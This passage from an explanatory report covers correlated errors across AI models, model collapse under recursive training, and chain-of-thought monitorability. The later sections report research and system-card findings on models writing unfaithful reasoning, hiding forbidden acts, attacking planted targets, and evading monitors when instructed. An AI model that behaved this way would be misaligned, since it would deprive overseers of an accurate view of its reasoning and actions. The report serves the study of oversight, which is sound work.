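Begin and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to preference training. In Tülu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Parikh tested the same family and found that supervised fine-tuning did the most to bring its answers closer to those of other companies' models, while preference training moved them slightly away. The two results are compatible because Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model, while Parikh compared a model with those of other companies. A model can become more repetitive without becoming more like other companies' models, so a developer has to measure the two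 separately.

### People whom every system rejects

Individuals risk getting the same unfavourable decision from every system. A job applicant who fails one employer's automated screening can apply elsewhere, but that helps little if all the employers' systems rank applicants alike.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm ranked all the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. The systemic exclusion rate is the share of applicants whom no firm interviews. If n firms rank applicants independently and at random, the expected rate is 0.75ⁿ, which is 24% for five firms and 0.3% for twenty. If all the firms use the same model, the rate is 75% however many firms there are. When twenty firms each used a different language model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

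Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and good systems should agree about them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a *conjunctive error*, which occurs only when every system is wrong about the same person. Measuring it requires knowing the right decision, which is rarely possible for rejected job applicants because nobody sees how they would have performed.

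Cohen and colleagues also distinguish two causes of conjunctive errors. Some errors depend on random choices made during training, and training several models separately on the same data makes it less likely that all of them will be wrong. Other errors occur because the data contain nobody like the applicant, so every model may fail in the same way. If a group of qualified people makes up 1% of applicants, a shared training set of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a set of 300 has a 5% chance. More data helps with this second cause, but more models don't. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how common each cause is in practice.

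Some applicants can be better off even when the exclusion rate is high. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation in which each firm could hire only one person. They averaged how much applicants liked their jobs, counting only those who found one. This average was higher when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from.

In the same simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. A shared model therefore reduces both the advantage of people who have time to send many applications and the value of trying again after a rejection.

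### The dispute over the baseline

Two models can fail on the same questions because they share training data or because the questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that estimates of excess agreement depend on how the analyst separates these explanations. Garg also co-wrote the correlated-errors study to which this criticism applies.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two unconnected models each have a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 10% chance of getting a hard one right. Both have an overall accuracy of 50%. A baseline based only on accuracy would predict that the models are both right or both wrong on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, of the questions. But the actual probability on every question is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. An analyst using this baseline would find 32 points of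 excess agreement even though the models have no connection.

Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to account for question difficulty. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses them to predict how likely the model is to be right. The residual is the actual result minus this prediction, and the correlation between two models' residuals measures agreement that ability and difficulty don't explain. On both leaderboards from the correlated-errors study, accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

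This doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If every model has learned the same error, a question about it looks hard. The method also gives each answer option its own difficulty, so it can attribute a wrong answer that every model tends to choose to the question rather than to a shared flaw in the models.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation, although these models probably have much in common. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, whose different mistakes helped distinguish questions that were hard in general from those that only OpenAI's models often got wrong. A set of similar models can therefore look independent when analysed alone. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement,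 so finding no excess correlation means little unless the analyst can justify what the baseline accounts for.

Jo and colleagues leave the question open for Helm. Its models differ almost only in overall ability. They could be independent apart from ability, or they could be too similar for the method to detect what they share. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that matched who had built them, not the subjects they were good at. The researchers conclude that some excess correlation is real there.

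The results for one-word answers also depend on the baseline. Parikh tested 5,460 pairs of models for unusual affinity and found it in 259. Adjusting for how often each model avoids the most common answer changed the number to 515. Adjusting also for how rare its other answers tend to be reduced the number to zero, although with 96 categories this last test could easily miss a real link between two models. When Parikh pooled the pairs by family, related models still shared particular rare answers more often than expected under the strictest baseline. So on both the one-word prompts and Hugging Face, the resemblance that remains is among models with a common origin. The evidence that models in general are more alike than people depends instead on a human baseline, for which there is still little data.

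### Choices to fix before measuring

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A newspaper that wants to know how many independent opinions it is getting should count every shared error, whatever its cause. An exclusion rate meant to show how many people have nowhere left to apply should also count them all. Someone who wants to know whether different training would make the models less alike has to remove the effect of difficulty first.

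Jo and colleagues recommend that analysts choose and justify the models, the questions and a set of reasonable baselines in advance, then check whether the conclusion holds under all of them. If it doesn't, the analysts should look for the reason, as with the two groups on Hugging Face. The same applies to other settings, because each of the following choices changed a result.

| Choice | What changed |
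|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Diamond was 30% of answers to "a gemstone" and 88% of answers to "a precious stone", though the second figure comes from fewer models |
| Written reasoning | 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with it than without it |
| Similarity threshold | 54% to 61% of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8 |
| Models included | OpenAI's models looked independent until the analysis included other companies' models |
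| Baseline | The number of unusually similar pairs was 259, 515 or 0 |

Fixing these choices also lets researchers follow a trend while the absolute level is in dispute. Parikh put 31 of the prompts to the same 41 models in July 2026 and again in September and October. The two sets of answers differed by 0.031 bits per category, and two random halves of the same data differed by 0.028, so the answers had changed no more than chance would explain. The comparison covers only models that were still available at the later date, so it can't show whether new releases are more alike than the ones they replace.

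## Loss of rare cases and of accuracy under recursive training

Future models will learn partly from text that today's models wrote, because such text is now on the web and developers also generate training examples on purpose. This recursive training can lead to *model collapse*, the loss of rare cases and later of accuracy. Model collapse builds up from one generation of models to the next, unlike the narrowing that post-training causes.

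### How the loss compounds

Suppose the news assistant writes 1,000 answers about the railway, 10 of which mention the village, and the developer trains the next version on them. Even if the new version copies the proportions perfectly, the number of village answers among its own 1,000 depends on chance. If it writes 7, the version after that starts from 0.7% instead of 1%. The number can drift up as well as down, but once a batch contains no village answers, later versions trained only on the previous version's answers can't learn about the village.

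Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens to words in a very simple language model, which records only how often each word occurs. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, the probability that it has disappeared after k generations is approximately e^(−λgₖ). Here g₁ = 1, and each later value follows from the one before: gₖ₊₁ = 1 − e^(−gₖ). The formula gives these probabilities:

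| Occurrences in the original data | Gone after 10 generations | Gone after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost never | 14% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly common words could survive for very many generations.

Continuous quantities, such as the length of an answer, lose their extremes in a similar way. Suppose the lengths follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², and the model consists only of estimates of those two numbers. The developer fits the model to n observed lengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those lengths most probable. The model then generates n new lengths, and the developer fits the next model to them.

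The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean x̄. The sample mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so these distances come out slightly too small:

Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right averages nσ². The second averages σ², because the mean of n values has a variance of σ²/n. Dividing the difference by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². With 100 samples, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

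The biased estimate is only part of the cause. When Suresh and colleagues divide by n − 1 instead of n, the expected variance stays constant, but the variance still tends to zero. Random changes in variance multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most chains of models, but grows enough in a few to keep the average up. In the maximum-likelihood example, the median chain has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37%. Larger samples slow the process roughly in proportion to their size.

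Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and a 2024 article in *Nature*. They distinguished *early collapse*, in which a model loses the tails of the distribution while its averages hold, from *late collapse*, in which its outputs vary little and no longer resemble the original data. The Gaussian example shows why averages are a poor guide to early collapse. After ten generations, the expected variance has fallen by only 10%. This doesn't change the mean, but it makes values more than four original standard deviations from it about 60% rarer.

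### Replacing real data or adding to it

In these examples, each generation's data replace all the earlier data. The main objection to this setup is that older human-written text stays available when a new model comes out, and new text is added to it, so a realistic test should let the data accumulate.

The difference is easiest to see in a model that estimates only a mean, from data with a variance of 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that if n new values replace the old data in each generation, each generation adds a sampling error of 1/n, so the total after 100 generations is 100/n. If the developer instead keeps all the data and adds n new values each time, the newest batch is half of the data in the second generation, a third in the third and so on. Its error therefore adds only 1/(4n), 1/(9n) and so on, and the total stays below 1.65/n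 however many generations follow.

Replacement can also be safe if the batches grow fast enough. If each batch is twice the size of the last, the total error never exceeds 2/n, but the twentieth batch must be about a million times the size of the original data. Xu and colleagues prove for a broad class of models that the batch size has to grow faster than linearly with the generation number, and faster still if the estimates are biased.

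Xu and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which showed that accumulation keeps the error under control in linear regression. Later results are more mixed. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring collapse, cites theoretical work that found lasting degradation in some conditions even when a constant share of the data was real.

Accumulating data may also fail to help if useful variables have already been discarded. Analysts with thousands of possible predictors often begin by keeping only those most strongly correlated with the outcome. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied what happens when models supply the outcomes used for this selection. Their test data had 4,088 gene-expression measurements for each of 71 observations. Over successive generations, the selected variables drifted away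 from those that would have been chosen using real outcomes. Predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real outcomes, because it could no longer use the discarded variables. Accumulated data help only if the right variables still rank highest in them; otherwise, more data only make the estimate of the wrong ranking more precise.

Models can therefore lose rare cases or accuracy even when their training data includes old human text, so developers still have to check for these losses.

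### Testing rare cases against an outside reference

An average over all questions can hide early collapse. If 1% of a test's questions cover rare subjects, a model that gets them all wrong loses at most one percentage point. Rare subjects need a separate test, with answers that no model wrote. For the news assistant, this could be a fixed set of questions about small-town court cases, checked against court records.

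Such a test also separates collapse from harmless narrowing. An assistant is collapsing if its accuracy falls first on rare subjects and then overall, but not if its answers become more alike while its accuracy on both rare and common subjects holds. The reference data must come from outside the training loop, because a model that has lost rare cases can still score perfectly against data that lack the same cases.

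Counting how often a rare category appears can miss the loss of its typical members. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on a mixture of real photographs of clothing and noisy versions of generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had altered other items enough for the classifier to label them as bags, while making the typical bags less typical. Similarly, the number of articles that a classifier labels "court reporting" could hold steady while ordinary court reports disappear.

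In the same study, the researchers tried to forecast the loss before running the whole loop. They trained many models for a single generation on different mixtures of data, then combined the results to predict the probability that the typical examples would fall below half their original share after six rounds. On simple two-dimensional data, the average error was between 3 and 6 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of generator, and 16 points for the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing from round to round. This is the longest warning any of these methods gave, but it requires knowing how much of each generation's data will be real, which a developer who collects text from the web doesn't know.

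Readers' impressions are likely to reveal a loss of accuracy later than any other sign. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models kept writing grammatical, confident text long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall. A developer therefore has to score factual accuracy separately from fluency.

### Falling entropy as a warning

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) tested whether the entropy of a model's predictions on a fixed set of examples falls before its accuracy does. Zhang measured accuracy by *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Perplexity on human text that the model hasn't seen provides a reference from outside the model's own output, although it mostly reflects how well the model predicts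 common words.

Zhang trained small language models recursively on simple stories in five runs. An alarm went off when entropy fell below half its starting value. A run counted as collapsed once perplexity rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed above that level. The alarm came before collapse in all five runs, with a median warning of two generations. Typically, the alarm came in generation 4 and collapse in generation 6.

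An experiment with GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, shows how much these thresholds matter. The table lists entropy first, then perplexity. In the third column, 10% of the data were real. In the fourth, a program reduced the influence of synthetic text when entropy fell.

| Generation | Unregulated | 10% real data | Regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 |
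| 2 | 2.64 / 23.0 | 1.69 / 32.9 | 2.80 / 23.4 |
| 4 | 1.25 / 50.1 | 1.79 / 33.8 | 2.51 / 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 / 130.0 | 1.98 / 31.9 | 2.55 / 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 / 208.0 | 2.21 / 29.7 | 2.46 / 21.0 |

In the unregulated run, entropy fell below half its starting value in generation 4, and perplexity passed five times its minimum in generation 7, which is three generations of warning by Zhang's rule. But perplexity had already more than doubled by generation 4, so a developer who treated a doubling as the start of collapse would have had no warning.

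The run with 10% real data would have set off a false alarm. Its entropy fell below half in generation 2, two generations earlier than in the run that collapsed, but then recovered. Its perplexity never rose much above the starting value. In the regulated run, entropy fell by 29% while perplexity improved by about a third, which is the harmless pattern. Entropy alone couldn't have distinguished this run from the first two generations of the unregulated run.

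A fair comparison of warning signs would set the same false-alarm rate for each. *Silent Collapse* doesn't do this. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) addresses the problem, but mainly with financial-market data and a recommender system. It includes recursive model training only as a secondary check.

Even two generations of warning can make repair easier. Zhang took models from different generations of one run and briefly retrained them with 0.5% real data. Perplexity fell to 57 for the model from generation 4, but only to 124 for the one from generation 8. With 10% real data and four times as much training, both fell below 40. Prevention was simpler than repair, since none of the small models collapsed when Zhang fixed the share of synthetic text at 27% or 50%. The 27% runs ended with slightly lower perplexity than the runs that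 used entropy to adjust the share. However, Zhang chose 27% afterwards to match the average in the adjusted runs, so a developer wouldn't have known in advance which share to use.

### SIGMA's spectral measure

Entropy gives little weight to rare cases. Gu and colleagues use a measure that gives them much more. Like the Vendi score, it starts from the eigenvalues, one for each direction in which the answers' embeddings vary. But instead of calculating the entropy of the eigenvalues, it adds up their logarithms. (The sum is the log-determinant of the *Gram matrix*, which holds the products of the embeddings' coordinates, added up over all the answers.)

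Suppose the railway answers about cost, travel time and the village have nothing in common, so that the eigenvalues are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. If the village's eigenvalue shrinks to 0.0001, the effective number of answers hardly changes, as under update A, but the sum of the logarithms falls by about 4.6, almost entirely because of the village. Adding a small constant to each eigenvalue keeps the sum finite when a direction disappears.

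Gu and colleagues used OPT-125M, a small language model, and about 1,000 short passages of technical documentation. In each generation, the model wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next model trained only on those continuations. The researchers ran two versions of this loop for 50 generations. In the restart loop, each generation began from the original model, so only the data carried over. In the continuing loop, each generation trained the previous generation's model further, so its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) carried over too. After each generation, the researchers gave the model the same prompts and measured how far the sum of logarithms had moved from its starting value.

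| Generation | Restart loop | Continuing loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −51 | −51 |
| 5 | −139 | −127 |
| 6 | −135 | −156 |
| 7 | −145 | −277 |
| 11 | −172 | −656 |
| 16 | −169 | −266 |
| 20 | −136 | −1,223 |
| 35 | −159 | −305 |
| 50 | −151 | −1,537 |

Spread across the embeddings' 384 dimensions, the final figures mean that variation in a typical direction shrank to about 68% of its original size in the restart loop and to about 2% in the continuing loop.

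For the first six generations, however, the two loops look alike. In generation 5, the restart loop had lost slightly more than the continuing loop, but it soon levelled off, while the continuing loop went on to lose almost everything. An alarm set at −100 would have gone off in generation 4 in both. The continuing loop's readings also recovered twice, around generations 16 and 35, so a developer who checked only then would have badly underestimated the damage.

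Gu and colleagues propose a second signal of early collapse. They calculate a more cautious version of the measure, assuming the worst about any answers left out of the sample, and look for a gap between the two versions. A gap appeared in the continuing loop but not in the restart loop. However, the two loops follow the same procedure in generation 1, when both train the original model on its own text, and the cautious measure had already fallen by 43 in one loop and by only 1 in the other. Collapse can't explain that difference. The calculations for the two loops may have left out different numbers of answers.

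In the continuing loop that Gu and colleagues tested, the spectral measure fell early, while the concentration of text in a few repeated phrases grew more gradually. The measure can therefore give some warning of visible repetition. The experiment does not show whether it also gives warning of factual errors, because Gu and colleagues measured neither factual accuracy nor perplexity.

### Several models learning from one another

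In recursive training on the web, many models learn from one another's text. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West tested whether a group of different models degrades more slowly than a single model. They use *knowledge collapse* to mean a decline toward a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas.

They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, so that each copy learned from a different part. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the text the copies had written and divided it among them again for the next round. They scored each group by its average perplexity on Wikipedia articles that none of the copies had trained on.

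The single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four did best. When Hodel and West used a larger model, the single model deteriorated more sharply and the best group size rose to 16. Adding 10% real data in each round lowered perplexity, most for the single model, but hardly changed the best group size.

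With OPT-125M, the single model had the best cumulative score for the first three rounds, and with GPT-2 for the first two. A test of short-term performance would therefore favour the single model, even though it collapses fastest. Hodel and West suggest monitoring how similar models are as an early warning of collapse. Their experiment supports similarity as a risk factor, but they set the number of models themselves and didn't test whether rising similarity predicts a later fall in accuracy. Each model in the larger groups also received less data per round, which can itself be an advantage once the data are poor. Their further tests suggest that this doesn't explain the whole difference.

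### Detecting synthetic text before training

The earliest possible warning comes from checking the data before any model has trained on it. Myakala and colleagues built SynthSentry, a tool that estimates how much of a collection of text is synthetic without knowing which model might have written it. It combines three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of phrases drops from common to rare, and how much each document's predictability differs across three small language models. These differences tend to be smaller for machine-written text. The score is the distance between these three values and those of a sample of human text, adjusted for how much each value normally varies and how the three vary together.

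Some human writing is naturally repetitive. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, the tool flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. When Myakala and colleagues set the threshold using a separate, larger set of clean documents, the rate was 4% to 7% in every field. However, most of these samples came from templates rather than real documents.

Combining the statistics didn't improve on the best single one. When the researchers mixed clean sentences with deliberately repetitive ones, vocabulary alone ranked the mixtures by severity with a correlation of 0.97, against 0.93 for the combined score. The repetitive sentences were easy to detect by counting vocabulary. The combined score might do better on fluent synthetic text, which keeps a broad vocabulary but uses fewer rare phrases.

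A high score also doesn't mean that training on the text will do harm. Myakala and colleagues trained a small model on collections in which 70% of the documents were synthetic and tested it on eight invented facts from the other documents. It recalled all eight in one version and seven in the other. Removing the highest-scoring documents didn't improve recall, and removing 75% of the collection lowered it to six and five because some of the deleted documents contained the facts. The facts were easy to memorise in such a small collection, so the test can't show that synthetic text is harmless. The synthetic text also came from only one generation of models, so the tool hasn't been tested on text from late in a recursive chain.

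## Whether people can follow how a decision was reached

A system can stay accurate and varied even when people can no longer follow how it reaches its decisions. In a reasoning model, the first place to look for signs of this is the *chain of thought*, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. People or other AI models can read that text and score it for each new version of the model. The scores can measure four properties, and a chain of thought can have one without the others.

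### Four properties of written reasoning

Suppose the news assistant has to choose the day's top story and writes, "The railway vote affects the most readers, so it goes first."

*Legibility* means that a person can read and follow the reasoning. The assistant's stated reason for choosing the railway is legible, but it would not be if it were written in private abbreviations. *Coverage* means that the text includes everything needed to reach the decision. If the assistant also weighed the railway against a flood and the text leaves that out, its coverage is incomplete. *Faithfulness* means that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. If the assistant really chose the railway because railway stories get more thumbs-up ratings, the stated reason is unfaithful, however clear it is. *Monitorability* is how reliably an observer can infer a stated property of the assistant's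 behaviour, such as whether it is chasing ratings, from its reasoning, its actions or both.

Faithfulness is the hardest to measure, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with its written reasoning. Researchers therefore use partial tests. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two. One adds a cue that changes the model's answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. The other alters the reasoning, such as by inserting a mistake, and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the reasoning.

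Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because even an unfaithful explanation can contain a useful clue, such as the assistant's passing remark that railway stories rate well. But monitorability has no single value, since it depends on the property being monitored and the observer's skill.

### Google DeepMind's ratings

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have a language model rate a chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. In one example, the problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A chain of thought that only takes the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it omits where the 25 came from. A complete solution in German to a question in English gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

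They rate only correct answers to hard questions. On an easy question, the model may not need to write anything down, so the text may be a justification made up afterwards. If the model gets a question wrong, muddled text may reflect a lack of ability.

Emmons and colleagues checked the rating model by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Encoding or garbling the text cut legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, depending on the damage. Removing steps lowered coverage but often left the remaining text just as legible. The researchers then rated five models on difficult tests of science, mathematics and puzzle-solving.

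| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the rater and one of the models rated. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating instead, the results were similar, but Qwen3's legibility dropped to 93.6%. That drop is larger than any difference between models in the legibility column, so the scoring model has to stay the same here too.

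Scores this close to the maximum can still give early warning of a decline, though they leave no room to show improvement. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced such a decline by training GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer words. Another AI model rated the results on the same scale, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product). On graduate-level science questions, this combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. It also fell at both points on two other tests, though by less.

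The ratings can miss some kinds of opacity. A model can argue for one answer in its chain of thought, give a different one, and still get full coverage if the steps that support the final answer appear somewhere in the chain. A model that says it guessed on a multiple-choice question also gets full coverage, whether or not it did. Emmons and colleagues designed the ratings for ordinary conditions, not for models that try to deceive. They advise developers not to train models to score well on the ratings, because of Goodhart's law.

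### What a monitor can detect

Guan and colleagues introduced a set of tests in 2025 that measures monitorability more directly. One model performs a task, and a second model, the *monitor*, answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluator then compares the monitor's answer with the truth. As Fu and colleagues describe them, the tests are of three types:

- In an *intervention* test, the evaluator changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the result.
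- In a *process* test, the monitor has to find the steps that led to a correct answer, such as the theorems that the model used in a proof.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor has to predict something that the evaluator can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The monitor may see only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Comparing the three shows how much the reasoning adds.

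Guan and colleagues score the results with a measure called g-mean². In its simple form, it is the true positive rate (sensitivity) times the true negative rate (specificity). A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the real cases but clears no harmless ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, even if 99% of cases are harmless and it is right 99% of the time. A monitor that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25, so a score above zero doesn't mean the reasoning helped the monitor.

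Intervention tests need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose the news assistant answers a question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. It gives the hinted answer 50 times with the hint and 10 times without it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 40 of the 50, or 80%. If the monitor flags 30 of the 50, its observed true positive rate is 60%. Guan and colleagues divide this by the 80% and get 75%, as if all 30 flags fell on the 40 answers that the hint caused. In general, if p₁ and p₀ are the shares of hinted answers with and without the hint, the corrected rate is

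min(1, observed rate / R), where R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The full score multiplies this by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs that included the hint but didn't produce the hinted answer, and one for runs without the hint.

Fu and colleagues showed that the corrected rate is only an upper limit. In the example, 10 of the 30 flags could have been on the 10 answers that the assistant would have given anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 20 of the 40 answers that the hint caused, or 50%. The lower limit is (observed rate + R − 1) / R, or zero if that is negative. The choice of limit can reverse a trend. In one of their experiments, a model's score rose by 12 points out of 100 after training when they used the upper limit, but fell by 6 when they used the lower one.

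Chance can also distort the score. If evaluators keep only the questions on which a hint seemed to have an effect, they will tend to keep those where random variation exaggerated the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore uses one set of answers to choose the questions and another to calculate the score, a procedure taken from Guan and colleagues.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

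OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in what a monitor can learn from the chain of thought. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor for both models. The results below come from ordinary conditions, in which nobody encouraged the models to evade monitoring.

| What the monitor saw | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
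|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often. At the medium reasoning setting, where it wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored lower on almost every test. Coverage ratings should also reflect this change, because an empty chain of thought contains none of the steps behind a correct answer.

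When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two. One of those two measures whether a patient's opinion sways the answers to health questions. Adding the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them, a loss of faithfulness that persisted in the longer chains of thought.

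Matching the lengths helps to explain the decrease, but in practice a monitor has to work with whatever the model writes at the setting people use. A developer who reported only the matched comparison would make Astra look easier to monitor than it is.

Astra's higher score from actions alone is partly a real improvement. On two tests, its final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. On a third, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding a forbidden act, and OpenAI did not find that it was any less intent on doing so. On a fourth, the scores differed because the monitor wrongly flagged more of GPT-5.6 Sol's harmless runs. The score can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to openness, and someone has to read the individual cases to find out why it rose.

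Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model that writes down less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Counting actions avoids this problem. When OpenAI planted forbidden targets in very hard hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. This supports OpenAI's view that Astra behaves better, although the exercise tests only one kind of misbehaviour.

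### Controllability as an early sign

*Controllability* is a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. OpenAI measures it with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is desirable because a model that can't follow such instructions is less likely to be able to disguise its reasoning from a monitor.

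Short texts are easier to control than long ones, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), the models followed the instruction in these shares of cases:

| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI treats controllability as an early warning because a model would need the ability to shape its reasoning before it could use that ability against a monitor. Consistent with this, controllability rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, before the decrease in monitorability that OpenAI reported for Astra. When instructed to evade monitoring in adversarial tests, Astra also succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

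However, three models from one company aren't enough to establish a lead time. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the correlation between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction given and the monitorability test used. A given rise in controllability therefore doesn't predict a given fall in monitorability.

OpenAI also doesn't know why Astra's controllability is so high. It rose during reinforcement learning, more than it had with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. The rise coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning, which would also make chains of thought shorter. If one underlying change caused both, controllability may rise at the same time as monitorability falls, too late to serve as an early warning.

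### Training can raise or lower monitorability

More training doesn't always make reasoning harder to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models by reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct and properly formatted answers. They tested monitorability mainly through interventions with hints. The table gives the average change in g-mean² for the two models.

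| Training data | First 300 steps | Steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the highest score in the period, so random ups and downs exaggerate the early gains. The differences between kinds of data are still informative. Training one of the models on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and considerably on code. Higher ability didn't reliably go with higher monitorability.

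When Xiong and colleagues allowed one model to write up to 8,192 tokens during training instead of 4,096, its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They suggest that a tight limit teaches the model to write concise, informative reasoning. Length had a different effect in OpenAI's tests, so a given model may be easier to monitor when it writes more, but harder to monitor after training that permits very long reasoning. Training on hard problems led to an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

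Models whose responses had become less varied were often easier to monitor. On one medical test, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 for the smaller model. A model can therefore show signs of homogenising while appearing to become more open, and a developer who tracks only one of the two would misjudge the overall change.

The improvement may also be partly superficial. Higher scores went with more attention to the prompt, both in the reasoning and in the answer, and with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. (Attention is the weight that the model gives to earlier parts of the text.) A model that closely follows its prompt tends to mention a hint in it, even if its reasoning has little effect on its answer. To check this, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and looked at whether the answer changed with it. The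 results agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks for the larger model, but the agreement varied more for the smaller one.

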